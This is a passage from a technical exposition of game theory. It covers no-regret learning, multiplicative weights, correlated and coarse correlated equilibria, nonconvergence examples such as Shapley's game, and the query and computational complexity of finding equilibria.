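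They also simulated a development process that repeatedly rated eight strategies for a game and replaced the two lowest-rated with random new ones. In a zero-sum game, both average scores and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium, but in a general-sum game only deviation ratings did.

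## No-regret learning in zero-sum and general-sum games

Players can also learn a game by playing it many times and shifting towards actions that have worked well, without estimating anyone else's payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium if neither player would have done much better by always playing one action. In a general-sum game, the same condition leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, which may require the players to coordinate.

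### Regret and multiplicative weights

Suppose two players meet for T rounds and use mixed strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t. Their regrets, measured against the best single action in hindsight, are

R₁ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ and R₂ = maxⱼ Σₜ (xₜᵀB)ⱼ − Σₜ xₜᵀByₜ.

Regret can be negative, since a player who switches actions at the right times can do better than every fixed action. A learning method has "no regret" if the average regret, R/T, falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponents do.

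Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard example. A player with d actions and a step size η > 0 does the following:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have earned on average, and multiply its weight by exp(η × that payoff).

Suppose a matching pennies player with learning rate η = 0.5 starts with a weight of 1 on both Heads and Tails, and the opponent plays Heads with probability 0.6. The player's expected payoff is 0.2 for Heads and −0.2 for Tails, so the weights become exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 and exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and the player plays Heads with probability 0.55 in the next round.

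If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a short argument bounds the regret. The final weight of the best action is exp(η × its total payoff), and the sum of all the weights is at least this large. That sum starts at d. In a round where the player expects to earn m, it grows by a factor of at most exp(ηm + η²/8), by the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. Therefore

exp(η × best action's total) ≤ d × exp(η × player's total + η²T/8).

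Taking logarithms gives

R ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT/8, which is √(T ln d / 2) when η = √(8 ln d / T).

With ten actions, 461 rounds and η = 0.2, the average regret is at most 0.05. This bound holds however the opponent behaves, even if the opponent adapts to the player's every move.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Low regret is a statement about the players' joint behaviour, and to describe it we need distributions over combinations of actions. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination s from a joint distribution μ and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player gains by disobeying. For every player i, recommended action a and alternative b,

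Σ over s₋ᵢ of μ(a, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a player must decide whether to ignore the mediator before hearing the recommendation. The distribution is an ε-CCE if, for every player i and every fixed action b,

E[uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(s)] ≤ ε, with s drawn from μ.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (CE) in which the recommendations are independent, and every CE is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Rock–paper–scissors shows that a CCE need not be a CE. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three actions uniformly at random and recommends it to both players. Every round is a draw, which pays 0, and a player who commits to any one action in advance also averages 0, so this is a CCE. But a player who is told to play Rock knows that the opponent was told the same, and can win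 by playing Paper. With two actions per player, the definitions coincide, because committing to one action changes what a player does only when the other is recommended.

The record of T rounds defines a joint distribution over actions, in which a past round is picked at random and the players act as they did in it. A player who deviates to a fixed action b gains the average of what b would have gained in those rounds, so the player's largest possible gain is R/T, where R is the player's regret. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) states that the record's CCE gap equals the largest regret of any player divided by T. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, the record is an ε-CCE, in any game with any number of players. To get a CE, players need low swap regret, which compares their payoff with what they would have received by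 replacing every use of one action with another.

### Where the payoffs cancel

A CCE in general requires a shared signal, whereas an equilibrium strategy is something a player can use alone. To get separate strategies from the record, we can average each player's strategies over time:

x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ and ȳ = (1/T) Σₜ yₜ.

In a zero-sum game, B = −A. If each player's average regret is at most ε, then

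maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − (1/T) Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ ≤ ε,

(1/T) Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − minⱼ (x̄ᵀA)ⱼ ≤ ε.

The same average payoff appears in both lines, once as what the row player earned and once as what the column player paid. When we add the lines, it cancels:

maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (x̄ᵀA)ⱼ ≤ 2ε.

The left side is the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ), so each average strategy guarantees its player a result within 2ε of the value. In a 10 by 10 game with payoffs between 0 and 1, two players using multiplicative weights reach a duality gap of 0.1 in 461 rounds. Each round provides much more information than a noisy sample in the plug-in method, because each player learns the expected payoff of all ten actions.

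The calculation also proves the minimax theorem. The first term is at least the smallest loss the column player can guarantee when committing first, and the second is at most the largest payoff the row player can guarantee. These two guarantees therefore differ by at most 2ε. Multiplicative weights can make ε arbitrarily small, so the guarantees are equal.

MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, proves a version that starts from any ε-CCE, whether or not learning produced it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' marginal strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof compares each player's payoff under the joint distribution with the payoff when both players use their marginal strategies independently. In any two-player game, a player earns at most ε more from independent play, because an ε-CCE limits the gain from switching to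 any fixed strategy, including the player's own marginal. In a zero-sum game, a player also earns at most ε less, because any loss is the opponent's gain. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves the same 2ε result for two-player zero-sum games played over many states.

Only the average strategies are safe to use, because the current strategies may never converge. In matching pennies, let x and y be the players' probabilities of Heads. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/16, and every round of multiplicative weights makes it smaller unless both players are already at 1/2. If both start at 0.6 with η = 0.5, they move to 0.647 and 0.551, and the product falls from 0.0576 to 0.0565. When the strategies are plotted by their log-odds, the points with the same product form closed curves around the equilibrium. Each update is a straight step along the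 tangent to the current curve, and because the curves enclose convex regions, the step always lands outside. The players circle the equilibrium in a widening spiral while their averages approach it. The preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which averages converge although the current strategies cycle or are even chaotic. It also names methods whose current strategies do converge in zero-sum games, such as optimistic mirror descent.

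### Two hunters who take turns

Without B = −A, the same two regret bounds add up to

total gain from deviating ≤ 2ε + [(1/T) Σₜ xₜᵀ(A + B)yₜ − x̄ᵀ(A + B)ȳ],

where the total gain is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from (x̄, ȳ). The bracket compares the players' total payoff in the actual record with their total payoff if each used their average strategy independently. In a general-sum game, both players may be earning more from the way their actions line up, and averaging destroys this.

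Suppose two hunters hunt stag together in half of the rounds and hare in the other half, perhaps using the weather to coordinate. Each earns 4 in the stag rounds and 3 in the hare rounds, for an average of 3.5. The empirical distribution of their play is a correlated equilibrium (CE), because they play one of the game's two pure equilibria in every round, so neither can gain by deviating. Each hunter's average regret is −0.5, since the best fixed action, always hunting hare, would have earned 3.

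Each hunter's average strategy is to choose Stag with probability 1/2. If they play these averages independently, each earns 2.5, and either could gain 0.5 by always hunting hare, however long the record is. This matches the formula. The total regret is −1, and the total payoff is 7 in the record and 5 under independent play, so the total gain is at most −1 + 2 = 1.

A low regret bound doesn't exclude hunters who take turns, but it doesn't mean that learners will end up doing so. If both hunters use multiplicative weights and initially play each action with probability 1/2, Hare earns more from the first round on, and they settle on hunting hares.

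The cancellation extends a little beyond zero-sum games. The bracket is zero whenever each entry of A + B is a row term plus a column term, because the expected value of such a sum depends only on the players' average strategies. This covers the sit-out game in which an outsider pays the row player a bonus. If every entry of A + B is between −η and η, the bracket is at most 2η, so learning works nearly as well in nearly zero-sum games.

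### A game with one equilibrium and no convergence

The hunters' game has three equilibria, but Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) shows that similar trouble can arise in a game with only one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's action, while the column player wants to play 3 against 1, 1 against 2 and 2 against 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3.

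Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best action against the opponent's past frequencies. Julia Robinson had proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, and K. Miyasawa had extended the result to all games with two actions per player. In Shapley's game, suppose both players start with action 1. The column player soon prefers 3, the row player follows to 3, the column player moves on to 2, and so on through the cycle

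(1,1) → (1,3) → (3,3) → (3,2) → (2,2) → (2,1) → (1,1).

The players stay in each cell longer every time, because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. In the long run, each stay is about θ ≈ 1.466 times as long as the one before, where θ solves θ³ − θ² = 1, and the stays become about 9.9 times as long over a full cycle. Each stay makes up nearly a third of the history by the time it ends, so the frequencies never settle and instead approach a six-sided loop around the equilibrium.

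At the end of each long stay in (1,1), the column player has chosen the three actions in about 59%, 28% and 13% of all rounds, and the row player in 41%, 41% and 19%. If both players sampled independently from these averages, the row player would earn 0.378 but could earn 0.594 by always choosing 1. The Nash gap therefore returns to 0.217 at the end of every stay.

Yet the players' average regret is close to zero. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who always picks the action that would have done best so far has total regret of at most 1 per change of action. The stays grow so fast that a million rounds contain only a few dozen changes. The record of play therefore becomes very close to a CCE, while the averages stay away from the only Nash equilibrium. Both players also do better than in that equilibrium, because the cycle avoids the three cells where both get 0. At the end of a long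 stay, one has averaged about 0.59 per round and the other 0.41, compared with 1/3 each in equilibrium.

Shapley proved that fictitious play fails to converge in a whole class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, show that this behaviour is not peculiar to fictitious play. They prove that a cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, and they give a polynomial-time test for whether a particular cycle is stable. They also survey earlier work showing that the averages still converge to equilibrium on a stable four-cell cycle, which is the kind fictitious play follows in matching pennies. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved that in a two-player game with an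 equilibrium that uses every action, the averages cannot converge if play follows a longer cycle. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives another 3 by 3 game with a single equilibrium, in which fictitious play follows a much more complicated path than in Shapley's.

### Zero-sum games on networks

The number of players and the uniqueness of the equilibrium do not determine whether the players' time-averaged strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour on a network, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is zero-sum if all players' payoffs always add up to zero.

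Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, prove that every CCE in such a game yields a Nash equilibrium, and that linear programming finds equilibria efficiently. The cancellation argument needs only one more step than before. Because a player's payoff is a sum over neighbours, what a fixed action earns against the record depends only on each neighbour's average strategy. If each of n players has average regret of at most ε, then

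Σᵢ (best payoff of i against the others' averages) ≤ nε + Σᵢ (average payoff of i in the record) = nε + 0.

When the players independently use their average strategies, their payoffs also add up to zero. Their gains from deviating therefore add up to at most nε, and no single player can gain more than that.

Both conditions matter. In the three-player stag hunt, a passive third player loses whatever the hunters gain. The game is zero-sum but not polymatrix, because the third player's payoff depends on the two hunters jointly. When the hunters take turns as before, the third player averages −7 per round over the recorded play but gets −5 against the hunters' average strategies, and each hunter still gains 0.5 by deviating from those averages.

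Cai and colleagues point out that other properties of two-player zero-sum games do not carry over to networks: payoffs can differ between equilibria, combining strategies from different equilibria need not give an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy need not guarantee its player the equilibrium payoff. To see how payoffs can differ, suppose a clerk must either take 1 from Ann and give it to Ben, or take 1 from Ben and give it to Ann. Ann and Ben have nothing to decide. The clerk always ends up with 0, so every strategy the clerk can choose gives an equilibrium, and Ann's equilibrium payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. Learning finds an equilibrium in this game, but the game has no single value.

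In *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, Bailey (2024) shows that equilibria are often not unique in a related class of games, where strategies are vectors of any real numbers instead of probabilities. An equilibrium of such a game solves a system of linear equations, and in a zero-sum game the system's matrix M satisfies M = −Mᵀ. When M has an odd number of rows, det M = det(−Mᵀ) = −det M, so the determinant is zero and the equilibrium is never unique. Bailey also studies continuous-time gradient descent, in which players constantly adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoffs, and proves that its time average converges to the equilibrium closest to the starting point. Two groups of players in the same game can therefore learn different equilibria if they start from different strategies.

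### Can any learning rule reach Nash equilibrium?

Shapley's example leaves open whether another rule would converge in every game. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) rules this out for a large class of uncoupled rules. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on their own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Multiplicative weights and fictitious play are both uncoupled.

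Their proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a circle, and each picks one of two options. A player gets 1 for choosing differently from the next player and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, every player picks each option with probability 1/2. Suppose a smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule always converged to this equilibrium.

- By changing player 3's payoffs slightly, we can move the only equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2), for any y near 1/2. The rule must be at rest there.
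- Player 1's payoffs have not changed, and player 1 cannot react to player 3's payoffs. So in the original game, too, player 1 does not move when at y while the others are at 1/2.
- Player 1 therefore feels no pull back to 1/2 after drifting away alone, and the same holds for the other two.

At a stable equilibrium of the kind Hart and Mas-Colell require, the effects of the three players' strategies on their own rates of change must sum to a negative number. Here they sum to 0, which is a contradiction.

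This argument does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows their own payoffs also knows their opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell also observe that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, and suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which coordination has to come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

The result is weaker when players can randomize and remember a few past rounds. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), each player remembers the last two rounds. If every player repeated their action from one round to the next and the player's own action is a best response, the player plays it again. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. In every game that has a pure equilibrium, play eventually reaches one and stays there. Remembering only one round is not enough. For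 games with only mixed equilibria, a longer memory gets the average frequencies to an ε-equilibrium. This is essentially a random search and can be slow. In a two-player game with ten actions each and only one pure equilibrium, the players must hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes on the order of 10,000 rounds.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the uncoupledness condition and let a deterministic rule use every player's payoffs. They require only that the rule be continuous, stay fixed at every Nash equilibrium, and have a measure of progress that decreases everywhere else and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no such rule exists for the following game.

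| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria, and mixtures of neighbouring ones join them into a six-sided loop. The set of all strategy pairs is a solid with no hole. A convergent rule would continuously deform the whole solid into an arbitrarily thin tube around the loop, which is impossible for the same reason that one cannot shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

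The game is degenerate, meaning that some strategy has more best responses than it has actions in use. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for those Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule that picks an equilibrium and moves straight toward it. They extend the impossibility to ε-approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive measure, under the stronger assumption that the rule stays put at every approximate equilibrium. According to their preprint, the method works for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

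A rule that moves players straight toward an equilibrium is hardly learning, because the players must already know where the equilibrium is. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, make this objection precise by asking how hard a single step is to compute. They describe two families of convergent rules for non-degenerate games. The first contains the straight-line rules. The second divides the strategy space into slabs, and the players in each slab are drawn to a different equilibrium.

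For the straight-line rules, one step gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. If steps were easy to compute, equilibria would be too, and P would equal PPAD, the class of search problems for which finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest. Few researchers expect that. For the slab rules, they show that if steps were easy to compute, a randomised algorithm could quickly decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard problem. They also show that if any rule had both easily computed steps and an easily computed measure of progress, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, which researchers also think unlikely.

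It is still open whether some other rule whose steps are easy to compute always converges. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule would imply P = PPAD, even if it took exponentially many steps to converge. They also show that the usual method of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at a few points, is unlikely to settle the question.

### Faster learning in general-sum games

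Research on general-sum games has meanwhile made convergence to CCE much faster. The √T bound for multiplicative weights holds against any opponent, but when all players use similar rules, their strategies change slowly and the next round resembles the last. Optimistic Hedge exploits this by replacing the latest payoff in the weight update with

2 × (payoff in this round) − (payoff in the previous round),

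which counts the latest payoff once as a fact and once as a forecast, and takes back the previous forecast. Ha lists the bounds on each player's regret when everyone uses the same method. The table shows how they depend on the number of rounds T, with n players and at most d actions each.

| Year | Method | Regret after T rounds, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic mirror descent and related methods | √n log d × T^(1/4) |
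| 2020 | Optimistic Hedge, two players | (log d)^(5/6) × T^(1/6) |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | n log d × (log T)⁴ |
| 2026 | Optimistic Hedge | √n log d × log T |
| 2026 | ECHO-OFTRL | n²¹ (log d)⁴ |
| 2026 | HOOD | n³ (log d)² |
| 2026 | Optimistic Hedge with a small fixed step | Constant in T, of unknown size |

The last three bounds do not grow with T, so the CCE gap of the record shrinks like 1/T. The last bound is Ha's own, and its proof shows that a constant exists for each number of players and actions but does not give its size. ECHO-OFTRL and HOOD have explicit constants but need extra computation in each round.

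A bound that is constant in T is not always useful in practice. With two players and ten actions, n²¹ (log d)⁴ is about 59 million. If the unstated constant factor is near 1, plain multiplicative weights has a better guarantee for the first 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds. The corresponding figure for HOOD is 42, which the bound for multiplicative weights exceeds after about 1,600 rounds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, these results speed up the search for a Nash equilibrium. If each player's regret stays below a constant C, the duality gap of their average strategies after T rounds is at most 2C/T. In a general-sum game, these results only bring the empirical distribution of play close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria sooner. In Shapley's game, for example, the regret of fictitious play grows no faster than log T, but its average strategies still have a Nash gap of 0.217 at the end of every long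 stay at one action profile.

Players may also play badly despite a small CCE gap. Suppose two players get 1 each for choosing the same door, and each can also choose Door 1 with a needless fine of 0.1. In half of the rounds both choose Door 1 and pay the fine, and in the other half both choose Door 2. Each earns 0.95 on average, whereas committing to either door would earn 0.5, so this is a CCE even though each player wastes 0.1 in half of the rounds. A CE excludes the fine, because a player who is told to pay it does better by choosing Door 1 without it. Ha cites a 2026 method with swap regret of order √(log T), which leads quickly to a CE. But the hunters who take turns are already in a CE, and if they played their average strategies, each could still gain 0.5 by deviating.

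A sharper result holds for optimistic mirror descent. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) shows that two players who use it either come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point or produce a "strong" CCE, in which each player does strictly better than they would by deviating to any fixed action. The hunters' record is a strong CCE, since committing to any action in advance would lower a hunter's payoff by at least 0.5.

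All the bounds in the table assume that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action after every round. Players who see only noisy payoffs cannot get a 1/T rate in the worst case. This is because an ε-CCE of a zero-sum game yields a 2ε-equilibrium, which takes about 1/ε² samples to find.

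## Payoff queries and computation

A player using multiplicative weights must learn after every round what each of their actions would have earned. When the payoffs come from a simulator, each of those numbers requires a run. Theorists count these runs as payoff queries, in which the learner names an action for every player and receives all the players' payoffs for that combination. Later queries may depend on earlier answers, and computation is not counted. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* defines the query complexity of a class of games as the fewest queries with which some algorithm can solve every game in the class.

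Finding an exact equilibrium can take many payoff queries, even in a zero-sum game. In an N by N version of matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if both players pick the same number and loses 1 otherwise, and in the only equilibrium both choose uniformly at random. If the learner has read every cell but one and the last payoff breaks the pattern, its row earns a different amount from the other rows against a uniform opponent, so uniform play is no longer an equilibrium. The learner therefore has to read all N² cells.

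A very rough equilibrium, by contrast, takes only 2N − 1 queries in any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. Pick any row i, read all of it, and let j be the column player's best response.
2. Read the rest of column j, and let r be the row player's best response to j.
3. Let the column player play j, and the row player play i and r with probability 1/2 each.

The row player plays r, a best response to the column player's action, half the time. The other half it plays i, which can lose at most 1 relative to a best response. The column player's action is a best response to i, so it can fall short only when the row player plays r. Neither player can therefore gain more than 1/2 in expectation by deviating. With 1,000 actions each, finding these strategies takes 1,999 payoff queries out of a possible million.

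### About N queries for a zero-sum game

Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth found an algorithm that computes an approximate CCE of any N by N game with about N queries, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is a constant. One way to get such a count is to simulate two players who learn by multiplicative weights. In round t, the learner

1. draws a row i from the row player's current strategy and a column j from the column player's;
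2. queries every cell in column j and every cell in row i, which takes 2N − 1 queries;
3. updates the row player's weights with the payoffs in column j, and the column player's with those in row i.

The regret bound for multiplicative weights holds against any opponent, including one whose action is a random draw. The learner also needs to allow for luck in the draws themselves. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the list of drawn pairs after T rounds is, with probability 1 − δ, an ε-CCE with

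ε = (√(ln N) + √(ln(2/δ))) / √(2T).

In a zero-sum game, the two players' average strategies in such a record have a duality gap of at most 2ε, so the same queries find an approximate equilibrium. About N queries are also necessary. If one row always has payoff 1 and the others always have payoff 0, a learner who does not know which row it is has to try about half the rows on average.

For N = 1,000, whether the simulation saves queries depends on the accuracy. Finding a CCE with ε = 0.2 and 95% confidence takes 259 rounds, or about 518,000 queries, which is about half of the table's million cells. At ε = 0.05 the simulation takes 4,139 rounds and 8.3 million queries, many of them repeats, so reading every cell once would take fewer queries. The two methods take the same number of queries at ε ≈ 0.14. With a million actions per player, the simulation at ε = 0.05 takes about 12.7 billion queries,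 while the table has a trillion cells.

Noise makes the simulation more attractive, because reading each cell once is no longer enough. Suppose each query in the game with 1,000 actions returns random payoffs between 0 and 1. Estimating every cell to within 0.05 takes 3,501 samples per cell, or 3.5 billion in total. The simulation can use the noisy payoffs directly. A similar calculation that allows for the noise gives about 16,000 rounds, or 32 million queries, for the same bound of 0.1 on the duality gap.

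### About N² queries for a general-sum game

The simulation also works in a general-sum game, but there its output is only a CCE. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) proves that an approximate Nash equilibrium takes far more queries to find. For some constant ε > 0, any randomised method that finds an ε-equilibrium in every N by N game needs at least N^(2−o(1)) queries, where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows, so no method can do much better than reading the whole table.

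They proved this by bounding the communication needed to find an equilibrium. Suppose the row player knows only A, the column player knows only B, and they exchange messages until they find an equilibrium. The players could simulate any query algorithm by announcing the payoffs it queries, so a lower bound on the bits they exchange is also, up to a constant factor, a lower bound on queries.

1. Start with a hidden path in a graph, where the learner knows one end and wants another. Göös and Rubinstein choose a graph in which finding it takes about as many queries as there are vertices, up to logarithmic factors.
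2. Split the information between the two players. Each receives part of the data for every possible edge, and only the two parts together reveal whether the edge is there. Finding the end of the path now takes about as many bits as there are vertices, although the players can work out any one vertex's neighbours with a constant number of bits.
3. Encode the path in a continuous function f from a cube to itself, so that any point that f barely moves reveals an end of the path.
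4. Turn f into a game. The row player picks a point x and is paid to be close to the column player's point, while the column player is paid to be close to f(x).

In the last step, the row player's expected payoff against a random point z is

−‖x − E[z]‖² − Var[z],

and the row player has no influence on the variance. The best response is therefore the average of the column player's points. The column player's best response is f(x), so at an equilibrium x = f(x). Approximate equilibria similarly give points that f barely moves. The graph has N^(2−o(1)) vertices, nearly as many as the game has cells, and this is where the square comes from. The constant number of bits in step 2 matters because each action in the game lists such bits, and the number of actions grows exponentially with their length.

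Göös and Rubinstein compare the costs of the different kinds of equilibrium for constant ε. The last row adds the zero-sum case.

| Target | Queries | Bits exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | At least N^(2−o(1)) | At least N^(2−o(1)) |
| CE | At least about N | At most about N log N |
| CCE | About N, up to logarithms | A power of log N |
| Equilibrium of a zero-sum game | About N, up to logarithms | None |

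In a zero-sum game, each player can solve the game alone from their own payoffs, and any two solutions together form an equilibrium because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. In a general-sum game, an approximate equilibrium takes only about log²N bits to write down, so the difficulty is in finding one.

Up to a logarithmic factor, the communication bound also equals the number of rounds an uncoupled learning rule takes to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. For some games, any such rule is therefore about as slow as going through the payoff table cell by cell.

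The result does not give a figure for N = 1,000, since the proof specifies neither ε nor how quickly o(1) shrinks. It also fails for large ε. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* describes a randomised algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium for any fixed ε above 0.382 with about N log N queries, so about N² queries can be necessary only when ε is 0.382 or less.

### Thirty players with two actions

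A game with n players and two actions each has a payoff table with 2ⁿ cells. For 30 players, that is 1,073,741,824 cells, and reading one per second would take 34 years.

A CCE still takes few queries. In each round, the learner draws one combination of actions and queries it along with the 30 combinations in which a single player switches, for 31 queries in total. At ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, 2,261 rounds are enough, or about 70,000 queries. These cover less than a hundredth of one percent of the table, but they include every payoff relevant to the distribution the learner returns, because that distribution uses only combinations it has drawn. With two actions per player, the result is also an approximate CE. Randomness is essential, since deterministic algorithms take exponentially many queries even for a 1/2-CE.

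Players at a Nash equilibrium mix independently, so their strategies can spread probability over all billion combinations. Checking by sampling whether a proposed set of strategies is nearly an equilibrium still takes few queries, but finding one takes exponentially many. Babichenko (2018), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved this lower bound for well-supported equilibria, in which every action a player ever uses has a payoff within ε of the best. The proof again embeds a path in a function and the function in a game, but here each player controls one coordinate of the point.

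An ordinary ε-equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a well-supported one, because players may occasionally use a very bad action. Moving that small probability to better actions would repair one player's strategy, but when n players do this at once the changes add up, so the method gave a bound only for ε of order 1/n. *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) avoids this accumulation by replacing each player with a group whose majority choice counts as that player's action. Although a few members may choose badly, a majority almost never does. With n = 30 and ε = 0.01, each group has 72 members. The resulting lower bound for constant ε is 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) removed the log n factor from the exponent.

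These theorems describe how the number of queries grows with the number of players, but they don't determine how many a 30-player game requires. With Babichenko's constants, the lower bound for games with two actions per player is 2^(n/22,170), which is barely more than one query for n = 30 and reaches a million only at about 440,000 players.

When there are many players, making the game zero-sum does not reduce the number of queries needed to find an equilibrium. As in the three-player stag hunt, adding passive players whose payoffs offset everyone else's can make any game zero-sum without changing its equilibria or the number of queries.

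A short description of the game does help. Babichenko reports that Goldberg and Roth showed that when a description of length p determines all the payoffs, the number of queries needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium is polynomial in n, p and the number of actions. Their algorithm may still compute for a very long time between queries, and Rubinstein has shown that finding an approximate equilibrium in such games can be hard even with the whole description.

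### Solving a game whose payoffs are known

With two players, N² queries settle every question of information, and the rest is computation. The difference between zero-sum and general-sum games reappears here for the same reason as in no-regret learning. The sum of what the two players can gain by deviating is

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ + maxⱼ (xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀ(A + B)y.

In a zero-sum game the last term vanishes, leaving a maximum of linear functions of x plus a maximum of linear functions of y, which a linear program can minimise. In a general-sum game the last term multiplies the two unknown strategies together, and the function can have local minima that are not equilibria.

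Nash equilibrium is hard to compute in general-sum games because players must randomise independently, so expected payoffs depend on products of their probabilities. A correlated equilibrium (CE) drops this requirement. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities μ(i, j), and every expected payoff is linear in them. With two players and 1,000 actions each, finding an exact CE is a linear program with a million unknowns and about two million inequalities.

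Linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms for decades, but their number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Reducing a zero-sum game to a linear program takes only a few operations per cell, so the algorithm can find exact optimal strategies for an N by N zero-sum game in a number of steps polynomial in N, regardless of how many digits the payoffs have.

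This changes little for payoffs learned from samples, because averages have few digits. The average of 3,501 results that are each 0 or 1 is a fraction with denominator 3,501 and a numerator that fits in 12 bits. OpenAI's other result, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, concerns the simplex method, the most familiar way of solving linear programs. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the shortest route between two corners of a polyhedron along its edges can be longer than any polynomial in its size. The simplex method moves along these edges, so no rule for choosing the next edge can guarantee a polynomial number of steps from every starting corner.

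Computing equilibria in general-sum games leads instead to the class PPAD. Its standard problem is a version of the hidden path, in which two short programs compute the next and previous vertices on a path through a graph with up to 2ⁿ vertices. The path must end somewhere, so a solution always exists, but following it could take 2ⁿ steps. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Most researchers believe such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

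Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small. Chen, Deng and Teng then proved hardness for much coarser approximations, as *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts. Their result, as quoted in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026), is that finding a 1/r-equilibrium of an r by r game with rational payoffs between 0 and 1 is PPAD-hard.

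### Constant accuracy and the search over small supports

A learner with noisy data may accept a constant ε, such as 0.05, whatever the size of the game, and this allows a faster method. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta observed in 2003 that every game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of about log N/ε² actions, with repeats allowed. If each player's list is drawn at random from their exact equilibrium strategy, then by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the lists probably give every action nearly the same payoff as the exact strategies do. Trying all pairs of lists therefore finds an ε-equilibrium in time N^(O(log N/ε²)).

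This running time is called quasi-polynomial because its exponent grows only logarithmically with N. The algorithm is still infeasible in practice. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, each list has about 700 entries and the number of pairs has more than 4,000 digits.

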